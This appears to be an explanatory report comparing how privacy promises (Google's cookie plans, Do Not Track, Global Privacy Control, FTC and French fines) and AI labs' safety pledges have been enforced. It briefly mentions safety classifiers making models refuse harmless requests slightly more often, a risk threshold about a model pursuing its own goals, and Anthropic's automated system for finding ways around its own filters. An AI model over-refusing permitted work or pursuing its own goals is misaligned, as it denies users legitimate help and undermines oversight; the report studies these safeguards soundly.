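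But disbelief cannot explain the first delay, when most of the trade still took the plan seriously. After the dip, the share of sites using Topics also held steady at about 29% from September 2024 to April 2025, even though the industry no longer expected Google to remove the cookies. Companies may also have stayed away because the tools were poor. In the same Forrester survey, 69% of consumer marketers worried about whether the Privacy Sandbox could replace cookies, while 61% doubted that Google would remove them. The slow auctions were also a fault of the technology.

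### Did the US monopoly cases force Google's hand?

Google was fighting two large US antitrust cases at the time. In the search case, a federal judge ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and the Justice Department then asked the court to make it sell Chrome. In the ad tech case, another judge ruled on 17 April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for the tools that publishers use to sell ads. The remedies hearing in the search case opened on 21 April (Justice Department, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]*, 2025). Google announced the next day that it would drop the cookie prompt.

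Google may have kept the cookies for two reasons. Blocking them would have hurt competing ad firms, which would have looked bad while two courts were deciding how to limit Google's power. And if a court forced Google to give up Chrome, Google would no longer control what replaced the cookies. One person quoted by Marketing Dive argued that Google would then "need cookies for targeting, just like everyone else".

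The dates are weak evidence that the antitrust cases made Google keep third-party cookies. The CMA's (2025) notice proposing to release the commitments cites answers Google gave on 16 April, the day before the ad tech ruling, about how much people use Chrome's Incognito mode. So Google was probably reviewing its plans for Chrome before the ruling, although it announced its decision afterwards. The most important reversal, in July 2024, came two weeks before the search ruling and before the ad tech trial had begun. The search trial was over by then, so Google may have feared the result, but there is no evidence that this fear affected its plans for Chrome.

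Later events also count against this explanation. In September 2025 the judge in the search case declined to order the sale of Chrome. Google could then have revived the plan if the risk of losing the browser had been the main obstacle, but it retired most of the tools the following month. By then, though, few companies still believed in the plan, so reviving it would have been difficult.

Chavez said in April 2025 that "the regulatory landscape around the world has evolved considerably". He could have meant the US courts, the CMA, privacy law or all of them. The monopoly cases may have encouraged Google to drop the prompt, but the evidence for this is mostly the timing.

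### How strongly the evidence supports each cause

The causes are easier to compare against the separate steps of the retreat, since an explanation that fits one step may fail at another.

| Possible cause | Delays of 2021 and 2022 | Delay of April 2024 | End of full removal, July 2024 | End of the prompt, April 2025 | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA oversight | Likely in 2021 | Very likely | Likely | Likely | Strong |
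| Weak tools | Likely | Likely | Very likely | Possible | Strong |
| Disbelief in the deadline | Unlikely in 2021 | Possible | Likely | Possible | Moderate |
| Google's own lost revenue | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Limited |
| US monopoly cases | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Weak |

The two best-supported causes worked together. The CMA could obstruct the removal only if a competition concern remained, and one did because the replacement tools performed poorly. Doubt that the removal would happen then made the tools harder to improve, and each delay increased that doubt. Apple and Mozilla avoided this cycle because they had made advertisers no promise that depended on such tools, and no regulator was supervising them in advance.

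Google's finances probably determined how hard it tried to break out of the loop. A company that expected a large gain from removing the cookies might have set a firm date, accepted publishers' losses and argued its case before the CMA. Google could expect only an uncertain gain in market share, along with a possible loss on Search and YouTube and years of further supervision. Giving up was cheaper, even if revenue did not cause the trouble originally.

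This ranking relies on dates, incentives and public statements because Google has not published its internal discussions. Lost revenue would be a much stronger explanation if documents showed that Google's managers had compared forecasts of Search revenue with and without cookies before July 2024. Documents showing that Google had prepared a notice of removal for the CMA and withdrawn it after the test results would strengthen the case that the regulator and the weak tools led Google to give up.

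## Which ways of enforcing online privacy promises have held up?

Legal duties have held up better than industry promises, especially where a company could avoid the duty only by ending the practice it covered. For example, the advertising industry mostly ignored a browser signal it had pledged to honour, while California regulators fine companies that ignore a nearly identical one. Compliance with legal duties has still been patchy.

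### Six questions about any enforcement design

Six questions help apply the cost test to an enforcement design. The answers show how much a breach would cost the company and whether the company could avoid that cost by changing its plans.

1. What act does it require? The CMA commitments, for example, never required Google to remove the cookies.
2. Who can change the promise? A company that can rewrite its promise alone can do so as soon as the promise becomes expensive.
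3. Who checks? Outsiders can see a cookie arrive in a browser, but not what a company does with the data on its own servers.
4. What does a breach cost? An order to stop a profitable practice can cost more than a fine.
5. What remains if the company drops the plan? A duty attached to an activity, such as selling personal data, lasts as long as the activity does.
6. Whose interest must the enforcer serve? A regulator that acts to protect competition may have no power to demand more privacy.

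### Do Not Track had no law behind it

Do Not Track, which dates from 2009, is a browser setting that sends websites a signal asking them not to track the user. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a body set up by the main US advertising trade groups, promised at a White House event that its members would honour such a signal if users had actively chosen the setting. A few months later Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default, and the alliance told its members that they could ignore it.

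The condition was defensible, because a signal that a software company sends on everyone's behalf is weak evidence of what each person wants. But in practice it meant the industry had promised to honour the signal only while few people used it.

Privacy advocates and advertisers also disagreed in a W3C working group about what the Do Not Track signal required. The advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data, while the advertisers wanted them to stop only targeting ads. The Digital Advertising Alliance left the group in 2013, and the W3C closed it in 2019.

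California's Do Not Track law required only disclosure. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the state's privacy regulator, quotes the provision. A site that tracks people must disclose in its privacy policy how it responds to the signal, so a newspaper could comply by writing that it does not respond. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the collapse of Do Not Track to the lack of any law obliging anyone to honour it. Sites that ignored it faced no penalty, and most carried on as before. Chrome still offered the Do Not Track setting in July 2026.

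### Global Privacy Control has a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC) works in almost the same way as Do Not Track. The browser sends a 1 with each request to signal that the person does not want the site to sell their data or share it for advertising elsewhere. The W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which had protested against Google's U-turn on cookies, reviewed GPC in 2026. According to the minutes in W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026), one member asked how it differed from Do Not Track, and another replied that GPC had a law directly attached to it.

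California created a right to opt out of data sales in 2018. In 2020, a group that included researchers, browser makers and newspapers proposed the signal so that people could use that right without contacting every site. According to Rijo, the duty to honour the signal began in January 2021.

Suppose Maria, the reader from the earlier examples, lives in California and switches the signal on. When she opens the newspaper, her browser sends the 1 to the newspaper and to the ad company, which also receives the number from its cookie, 7319. The newspaper must now stop selling or sharing data tied to that browser. It cannot demand her name first under the rules, which the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) restates with amendments. If the newspaper knows who she is, it cannot treat a later visit without the signal as consent. Since January 2026 it must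 also show her whether it has processed the request.

The newspaper cannot change this duty. Unless it persuades Maria to consent, its main way to avoid it is to stop selling and sharing data, which is the result the law is meant to produce.

GPC also solves a timing problem with cookie banners. In the briefing, Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, explains that a page loads its parts one by one. If an ad company's code loads before the software that records people's choices, it sends Maria's data before the newspaper learns that she refused. GPC avoids this because the browser sends it with its first request.

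The briefing's list of example cases has one penalty from August 2022, against the cosmetics chain Sephora, and no other until July 2025. Penalties have come faster since, and regulators announced the last three cases in this table within a two-week period.

| Date | Company | Penalty | What regulators alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million | Ignored the signal and did not tell customers that it sold their data |
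| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million | Did not honour opt-outs, including the signal |
| November 2026 | FedEx | $2.975 million | Ignored the signal and falsely stated that it did not sell or share data |
| November 2026 | Polaris | $910,986 | Ignored the signal, and "Decline All" did not stop tracking |
| November 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million | Did not process the signal and made opting out needlessly hard |

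*CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) reports that investigators saw the "Decline All" button on vehicle maker Polaris's site trigger a Meta tracking pixel. The California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, also ordered FedEx to list its tracking technologies and test its opt-outs every quarter, according to the agency's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026). Hertz has similar duties, including testing on different browsers and phones.

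The outdoor clothing retailer Filson paid only $217,987 because it could not afford a multimillion-dollar fine. But CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) describes a tougher order against Filson. The company had 30 days to stop passing data from Californians' devices to ad tech companies, and it may not resume until it can certify that it meets detailed requirements. Delays in fixing its systems now cost Filson money, whereas before the order they harmed its customers' privacy.

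It is harder to establish how many companies obey the signal. According to the W3C review, more than 385,000 websites declare support for it, and Amazon received about 349.5 million opt-out requests in 2025, most of them from visits with GPC switched on. In a 2025 study by Rasaii and colleagues, cited by Zimmeck, switching on GPC cut the number of "intractable" (hard to get rid of) cookies by 30% on average.

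Rijo notes that a site's declaration shows only that it is aware of the signal, not that it complies. He also cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites, which found that Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases. According to Google's documentation, however, the company switches to non-personalised ads when it receives the signal in states with such laws.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. One of the ways Wilson lists for a site to comply is to keep sending data to an ad company that has agreed to restrict how it uses the data. An outsider who sees the data leave the browser may be unable to tell whether the site is complying. Regulators can demand contracts and internal records, but only from a few companies at a time.

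CalPrivacy (2026) opened a formal consultation on 4 December 2026 to try to close some of these gaps. The proposed rules would recognise GPC by name and require companies to honour the signal before they load trackers used to sell or share data. They would also clarify how the signal applies to cookie syncing, another name for cookie matching. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

### How Google's false statement about Safari became punishable

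The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it generally cannot fine them for a first deception. It can instead place a company under an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

Google came under such an order in October 2011. The FTC had accused it of breaking its own privacy promises when it used Gmail users' information to launch a social network called Buzz. The order forbids Google to misrepresent how it protects people's privacy. It also requires a privacy programme and regular outside assessments for twenty years.

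Google broke the order within months, according to the FTC. On a help page, Google told Safari users that they did not need to opt out of its advertising cookies because Safari blocked such cookies by default. But Safari accepted cookies from any site to which a person had submitted a form. Code in some of Google's ads made Safari submit an invisible form, so it accepted a Google cookie and then others from the same advertising domain. This let Google recognise people who had relied on its assurance.

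In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for a breach of one of its orders. Google also had to disable the cookies, but it did not admit liability. The FTC did not need to prove that the cookies were illegal or that anyone had lost money, because the order already banned false statements about privacy. Press coverage had already led Google to stop using the workaround in February.

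The official checks missed the workaround. Jonathan Mayer, then a graduate student at Stanford, discovered it. The first outside assessment under the order covered the months when the story broke, and it still found Google's privacy programme effective.

This way of enforcing promises works best for statements about the present that anyone can test, such as the one on Google's help page. It would have been much harder to use against the January 2020 cookie pledge, in which Google said what it intended to do, subject to conditions. The FTC would probably have had to show that Google did not mean what it wrote. A company can also reduce its risk by promising less, since an order against false statements does not oblige it to make any particular promise.

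### French fines did not depend on a promise

French law, which follows EU rules, requires a site to get a person's consent before storing advertising cookies on their device, regardless of what the company has promised. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, can enforce this rule itself, even against companies whose European headquarters are in Ireland.

The CNIL has fined Google over cookies three times:

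| Date of fine | Amount | Main breach |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | €100 million | Placed advertising cookies on google.fr visitors' devices without consent or proper information |
| December 2021 | €150 million | Let people accept cookies with one click but made them use several to refuse |
| September 2025 | €325 million | Did not obtain valid consent to cookies from people creating Google accounts, and showed ads among Gmail messages without consent |

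Each fine came with an order to fix the problem by a deadline and a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Google changed its cookie notice after the first decision, and the CNIL closed that order in 2021. After the second, Google added a "Reject all" button in France in spring 2022 and then extended it across Europe.

The CNIL got Google to fix the fault in each of the first two cases, and a visitor to google.fr can now refuse cookies with one click. But these changes were narrow, and the CNIL later found another fault in a different part of Google's business.

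### California's law for browser makers

For years GPC was little use to most people, because Chrome, Safari and Edge had no built-in way to send it. From 1 January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act requires every company that makes a browser to offer a built-in GPC setting. The governor signed it in October 2025, after vetoing an earlier bill in 2024. The setting must be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure", as quoted in Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.136* (2025).

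Consumer Reports sponsored the bill, and the browser makers Mozilla and Brave supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed it, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The version the committee analyzed also covered mobile operating systems, which the final law does not. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) lists other late changes, which removed browser engines from the bill and protected browser makers from liability when a website ignores the signal.

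The browser makers began acting before the deadline. In January 2023, a contributor who asked about adding GPC to Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, learned that Chrome was "still undecided" (Chivukula and Yasskin 2023, *Proposal of web facing feature about Sec-GPC implementation*). Three months after the law passed, *Intent to Prototype* (Czarnecki 2026) proposed building GPC into Chromium, and by August Google was preparing a setting for Chrome. Microsoft began adding the signal to Edge in October (Marteklas 2026, *Lepiej późno niż wcale*), and Apple included it in a test version of Safari in November. Laws in other states and the W3C's decision to adopt GPC as a formal project may have helped, but the timing fits the California deadline well.

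The law requires browser makers to offer a setting, but not to switch it on. Heer (2026), in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, found Apple's checkbox in the Advanced tab of Safari's settings, under a label he called ambiguous, while Apple's own anti-tracking features are in the Privacy tab. CalPrivacy might have to decide whether the checkbox counts as easy to find.

The law's reach is uncertain too. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) predicted that it would help people across the country, since companies might find it simpler to offer everyone the same browser. But *Chrome’s GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that Google will probably show the setting only where a law requires it. Google has a reason to limit the setting, because people who turn it on are harder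 to target with ads.

### Are the fines too small to matter?

Critics of privacy fines point out that large companies can easily afford them. The $22.5 million that Google paid in 2012 was about four hours of its revenue that year, the €325 million French fine was about eight hours of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, and $2.975 million is less than twenty minutes of revenue for FedEx.

Revenue is not the best comparison, though, because a company that breaks a privacy rule risks the fine for the sake of what the breach earns. Suppose an online shoe shop gains $400,000 a year by ignoring GPC, including what it saves on testing, and a fine would be $1.5 million. Ignoring the signal pays as long as the chance of a fine in any year is below

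400,000 ÷ 1,500,000 = 27%.

There are only a handful of cases a year and thousands of companies, so the real chance is far lower. The critics are right about first fines, then, at least for a company that cares only about money.

An order gives a company that the regulator has already caught more reason to comply. The shoe shop must now test its opt-outs every quarter, and the regulator knows to check them. If the chance of a second fine is 50% a year and that fine would be $3 million, ignoring the signal earns $400,000 a year but costs an expected $1.5 million. An order like Filson's also cuts off the income from sharing data until the company complies.

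The French cases support this reply, but the daily penalty alone may not explain why Google complied. Google could have paid €100,000 a day, or €36.5 million a year, indefinitely. It added the "Reject all" button anyway, perhaps because the CNIL could have fined it again, up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. Two percent of Alphabet's 2021 turnover was more than $5 billion.

Penalties can also be much larger. In August 2026, California's attorney general announced a proposed $17 billion settlement with Meta that would also force the company to change Instagram and Facebook (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The settlement does not concern cookies, and a court still has to approve it.

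Defaults probably matter more than any of these penalties, because most people never change their settings. Apple's tracking prompt sharply reduced the share of traffic on Apple devices that advertisers could track, without anyone having to catch each app maker that broke the rules. The French rule sets a similar default by requiring sites to get consent before storing advertising cookies. In California, companies can generally sell an adult's data until that person objects, and the browser law only makes objecting easier.

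GPC also depends on websites obeying the signal, so regulators must keep looking for those that don't. Browsers can block third-party cookies without websites' cooperation, although trackers may look for ways around the block. None of the laws described here requires browser makers to block these cookies.

### How the designs compare

The CMA commitments had closer official supervision than any of the other designs, but they did not outlast Google's plan.

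| Design | What act does it require? | Who can change it? | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? | What remains if the company drops its plan? | Whose interest must the enforcer serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track pledge | Honour the signal if the user chose it | The ad industry | Nobody with power to act | Some criticism | Nothing | Advertising companies |
| Global Privacy Control | Stop selling or sharing the person's data | California's lawmakers and regulators | Regulators and outside researchers | Usually $1 million to $3 million, plus testing or a halt to sharing | The duty, while the company sells or shares data | Californians' privacy |
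| FTC order against Google | Make no false statements about privacy | The FTC | Outside assessors, though a researcher found the breach | $22.5 million in 2012 | The duty, but only for claims that Google still makes | Consumers, mainly against deception |
| French cookie rule | Get consent before storing advertising cookies | EU and French lawmakers | The CNIL | €100 million to €325 million for Google, plus daily penalties | The duty, while the site uses such cookies | People's control over their data |
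| California browser law | Offer an opt-out setting | California's lawmakers | CalPrivacy, and anyone who opens the settings menu | No cases yet, as it starts in January 2027 | The duty, while the company makes a browser | Californians' privacy |
| CMA commitments | Consult, test and wait before removing the cookies | Google and the CMA, by agreement | The CMA and an independent monitor | A court order or a reopened investigation | Nothing, once the CMA releases the company | Competition |

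## What has happened to AI lab pledges that cost revenue or speed?

The leading AI labs have a fair record on pledges that require little sacrifice but a poor record on more demanding ones, several of which they have dropped, weakened or reportedly failed to keep. In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI did make some real sacrifices for safety, but Anthropic's longest delay came nine months after it had abandoned the pledge that might have required a delay.

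### What a pledge can cost an AI lab

Some pledges take little more than staff time, such as a promise to publish what a model can do. Others use up computing power. Labs train models on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and need similar chips to answer customers' questions, so they can't use the chips they give to safety research for their products. A promise to delay releasing a model costs sales, because customers can switch to a rival's newer one. A promise to do without a source of income, such as advertising, costs more as the number of users grows.

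In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

| Pledge | Who made it | What keeping it costs | When the cost falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models, report on them and protect them (2023) | 16 companies | Mostly staff time, though strong security is expensive | At once |
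| Pause if the required safeguards are not ready (2023) | Anthropic | Sales and a place among the leading labs | When a model becomes dangerous enough |
| Give alignment research 20% of the computing power secured so far (2023) | OpenAI | Chips it could use for products | Over four years |
| Use ads only as a last resort (2024) | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Income from people who use ChatGPT free | Every year, and more as users increase |

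### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own systems to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect their models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws and mark AI-made audio and images. They also promised to publish reports, research harm to society and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

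In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team then discussed the rest.

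The average was 52%, according to Wang and colleagues' published abstract. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. Scores on single indicators varied even more:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
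| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company describes what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The average for this commitment was 17%, and eleven companies got nothing. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but with eleven companies at zero and none above two thirds, it can't be more than 21%.)

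This only loosely fits the idea that companies keep the pledges that cost least. Helping citizens understand AI is cheap, yet no company met that indicator. The wording may explain this better than the cost, because the White House never defined what would count as meeting it.

### What the scores leave out

The study measured disclosure, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to disclose anything. A lab that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose this scores zero, and it may have a good reason for not doing so, since describing its defences could help a thief. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero hardly develop models and have few weights to protect.

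Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-made audio and images, many because they make neither. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study also doesn't show whether the commitments changed anything, because the researchers did not compare companies' behaviour before and after they signed. A company that had tested its models for years earned the same point as one that started because of the White House. The 52% average means that an outsider could confirm about half of the companies' promises, not that companies broke the other 48%.

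The commitments still have serious weaknesses. Nobody had to report on progress, and the July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state a specific goal, the evidence that would show it has been met, and a date for a public report.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

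Under the policy, once a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). For example, if tests showed that a model could guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus, Anthropic would need ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block such help and security against theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, even if customers were waiting. In the 2024 version, Anthropic described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

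Anthropic's pledge had an exit condition in a footnote. In 2023 the condition covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival whose AI was likely to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the second version to let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protection. Most readers seem to have missed this. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and did not correct it.

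Anthropic also changed smaller rules when they became inconvenient. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it changed a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, according to its log of changes. Anthropic published both changes and neither did much harm by itself, but they show how easily a company can amend a promise that only it controls.

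### Why Anthropic removed the pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement.

Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would also respond when a model crossed its thresholds, but the tests were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that a more powerful model was available before they finished.

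Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic expected, and some of the later requirements were more than any company could meet alone. The research institute RAND ranks the security of AI labs on five levels and considers the top one, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

The main argument, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one lab pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the labs with the weakest protections will set the pace. The lab that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

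The argument about competitors works only if enough users would switch to them, as an invented example shows. Two labs each have half of all users. Over a year, the careful lab's model carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster and the careless lab's a 3 in 1,000 risk, for a total of about 4 in 1,000. Each lab's risk is proportional to its number of users. If the careful lab pauses and all its users switch, the total rises to 6 in 1,000. If only a quarter switch and the rest wait, it falls to about 3.75 in 1,000. If a third switch, the total stays the same.

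The example leaves out the safety research that a paused lab would lose, and counting that loss would strengthen Anthropic's case. It also leaves out the value of a pause as a warning. A leading lab that stopped selling its best model because it was too dangerous might persuade governments to act after years of essays had failed to.

The timing gives critics another argument. Under the old policy, a model crossed a threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and Anthropic then had to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk that the model might pursue its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model had not crossed that threshold but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress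 into one. Anthropic wrote that it was acting before it reached the higher levels. That is better than breaking the rules afterwards, but it means nobody will know whether the company would have paused.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

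| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, unless the exit condition applies | Delay only in two specific situations |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Security against state hackers | Required at a later danger level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Future work on safety | Broad standards, mostly undefined | Public goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
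| Reporting | Mainly on individual models | A risk report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, in which case Anthropic would delay until its own safeguards matched theirs.

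These promises don't cover the most likely case, in which several labs are close together and at least one of them is careless. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that US companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart. So the delay promises would probably not have applied at any point this year.

Anthropic has kept some of the new, softer promises so far. By April it had started its planned projects on advanced security, and in August it published a long *Risk Report* (2026). In October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its own filters, nearly three months before the target date, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was for the system to match the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such flaws. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, and none of these goals requires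 it to hold back a product.

Anthropic also continues to revise the policy, and its policy page shows that version 3.4, the fourth revision in less than five months, took effect on 8 July. Not every change has loosened the rules. One of these revisions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, new powers over outside reviews.

### An honest correction or a broken promise?

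Williams and Freund were unhappy with version 3.0 at first but warmed to it later. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exit condition, which would tempt it to play down the danger of its own models. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they prefer to a promise the company would not have kept.

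The old pledge also gave Anthropic a strong motive to find that its models fell just short of the danger threshold, because crossing it would trigger a pause that could cost billions. Without the pause, the company can report a high risk more freely.

But the pledge did some good even if Anthropic was unlikely to pause. With it in place, releasing a dangerous model would have publicly broken the company's word and done more damage to its reputation. Removing the pledge reduced that damage, which is R in the cost test. Williams and Freund expect much less of a stir if a risk report finds an unacceptable danger and still justifies a release.

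They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting. They point out that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, it should push much harder for regulation, because a law would bind its competitors too. Amodei has since gone further in that direction, calling in November for a law that would let the government block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk.

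Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it was equally true in 2023. Any safety pledge that slows a company down gives an advantage to rivals that haven't made it. Anthropic made its promise knowing this, and won praise and recruits for it, so it can't easily present the problem as a discovery. It did learn that governments would be slow and tests unclear, which is a better defence.

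### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, it said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

That pledge contained a number, unlike Google's promise about "needs", but it left unclear how much computing power OpenAI had to provide each year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, it owed the research 20 units by 2027. It could have provided five units a year, or hardly any until the last year, without clearly breaking its word. And because "to date" fixed the amount, the pledge would take up a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as its supply grew. If the supply later reached 1,000 units, the 20 units would be only 2% of it.

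In May 2024 the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving the 20% share of compute it had been promised.

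OpenAI has never published figures that would settle the question, and the people Kahn spoke to may have been unhappy with the company. But Leike complained under his own name, and OpenAI could easily have answered with a number. The company said it would spread the work across its research teams, which might have kept the promise in another form, but outsiders could not check whether it did.

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest score for a period that includes these events. The two findings are compatible because the promise of computing power was not among the White House commitments. A company can also publish excellent reports on its models while giving a research team too few chips.

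### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's safety framework also requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model with dangerous abilities. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the clause better than permission to copy the least careful company. The duty to announce matters most, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it.

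The clause is still flawed because each lab can use another's behaviour as a reason to relax its own safeguards. Suppose three labs have safeguards that block 99%, 95% and 80% of dangerous requests. The first lab lowers its level to 90%, which is still more protective than the lab at 80%. The second is now the most careful, so it feels free to drop to 88%. Both remain above the weakest lab, as the clause requires, but the industry has become less safe even though no new danger has appeared.

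OpenAI wrote the exception into its rules in 2025, and Anthropic had a similar one in a footnote before it restructured its whole policy. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so OpenAI may change or remove its exception.

### From "last resort" to ads in ChatGPT

At a Harvard event in May 2024, Altman called ads a "last resort" for OpenAI's business and said he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. The test began in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free version and on Go, the cheapest subscription.

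This was a stated preference, not a promise, and "last resort" even implies that the time for ads may come. But it shows how the cost of restraint can rise even if a company's preference stays the same. Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it, and OpenAI must pay for the computing power behind each answer. Suppose ads would bring in $2 a month per free user. Doing without them would cost OpenAI $20 million a month with 10 million free users, and $1 billion a month with 500 million.

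When OpenAI announced the ads, it made new promises that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell people's conversations to advertisers. Keeping these promises could also become expensive, because advertisers pay more when they know more about a person, as they did with cookies. But breaking them would be more clear-cut than dropping a preference, and a regulator could treat it as deception.

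That February, Anthropic said that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of ads and that it would explain its reasons if it ever reconsidered. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so the promise costs it much less than it would cost OpenAI.

### The safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic followed its safety policy even though doing so cost money, and switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. They are mainly meant to prevent people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop them.

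Classifiers use computing power on every conversation they check. *Constitutional Classifiers*, an early 2025 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, reported that the method raised the computing cost of running a model by about 24% and made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often. The version that Anthropic put into service may have been cheaper, and the company has described the overall cost of ASL-3 as "reasonable".

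Anthropic provides the best example so far of a lab keeping a costly safety pledge. It had written the rule in advance, and when a model came close to the threshold, it applied the safeguards without being certain that the model had crossed it. It could still sell the model, however. The cost test would have predicted this outcome, since the extra expense was modest and an open breach would have ruined the policy's credibility.

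### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice within two months. Axios reported that on 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

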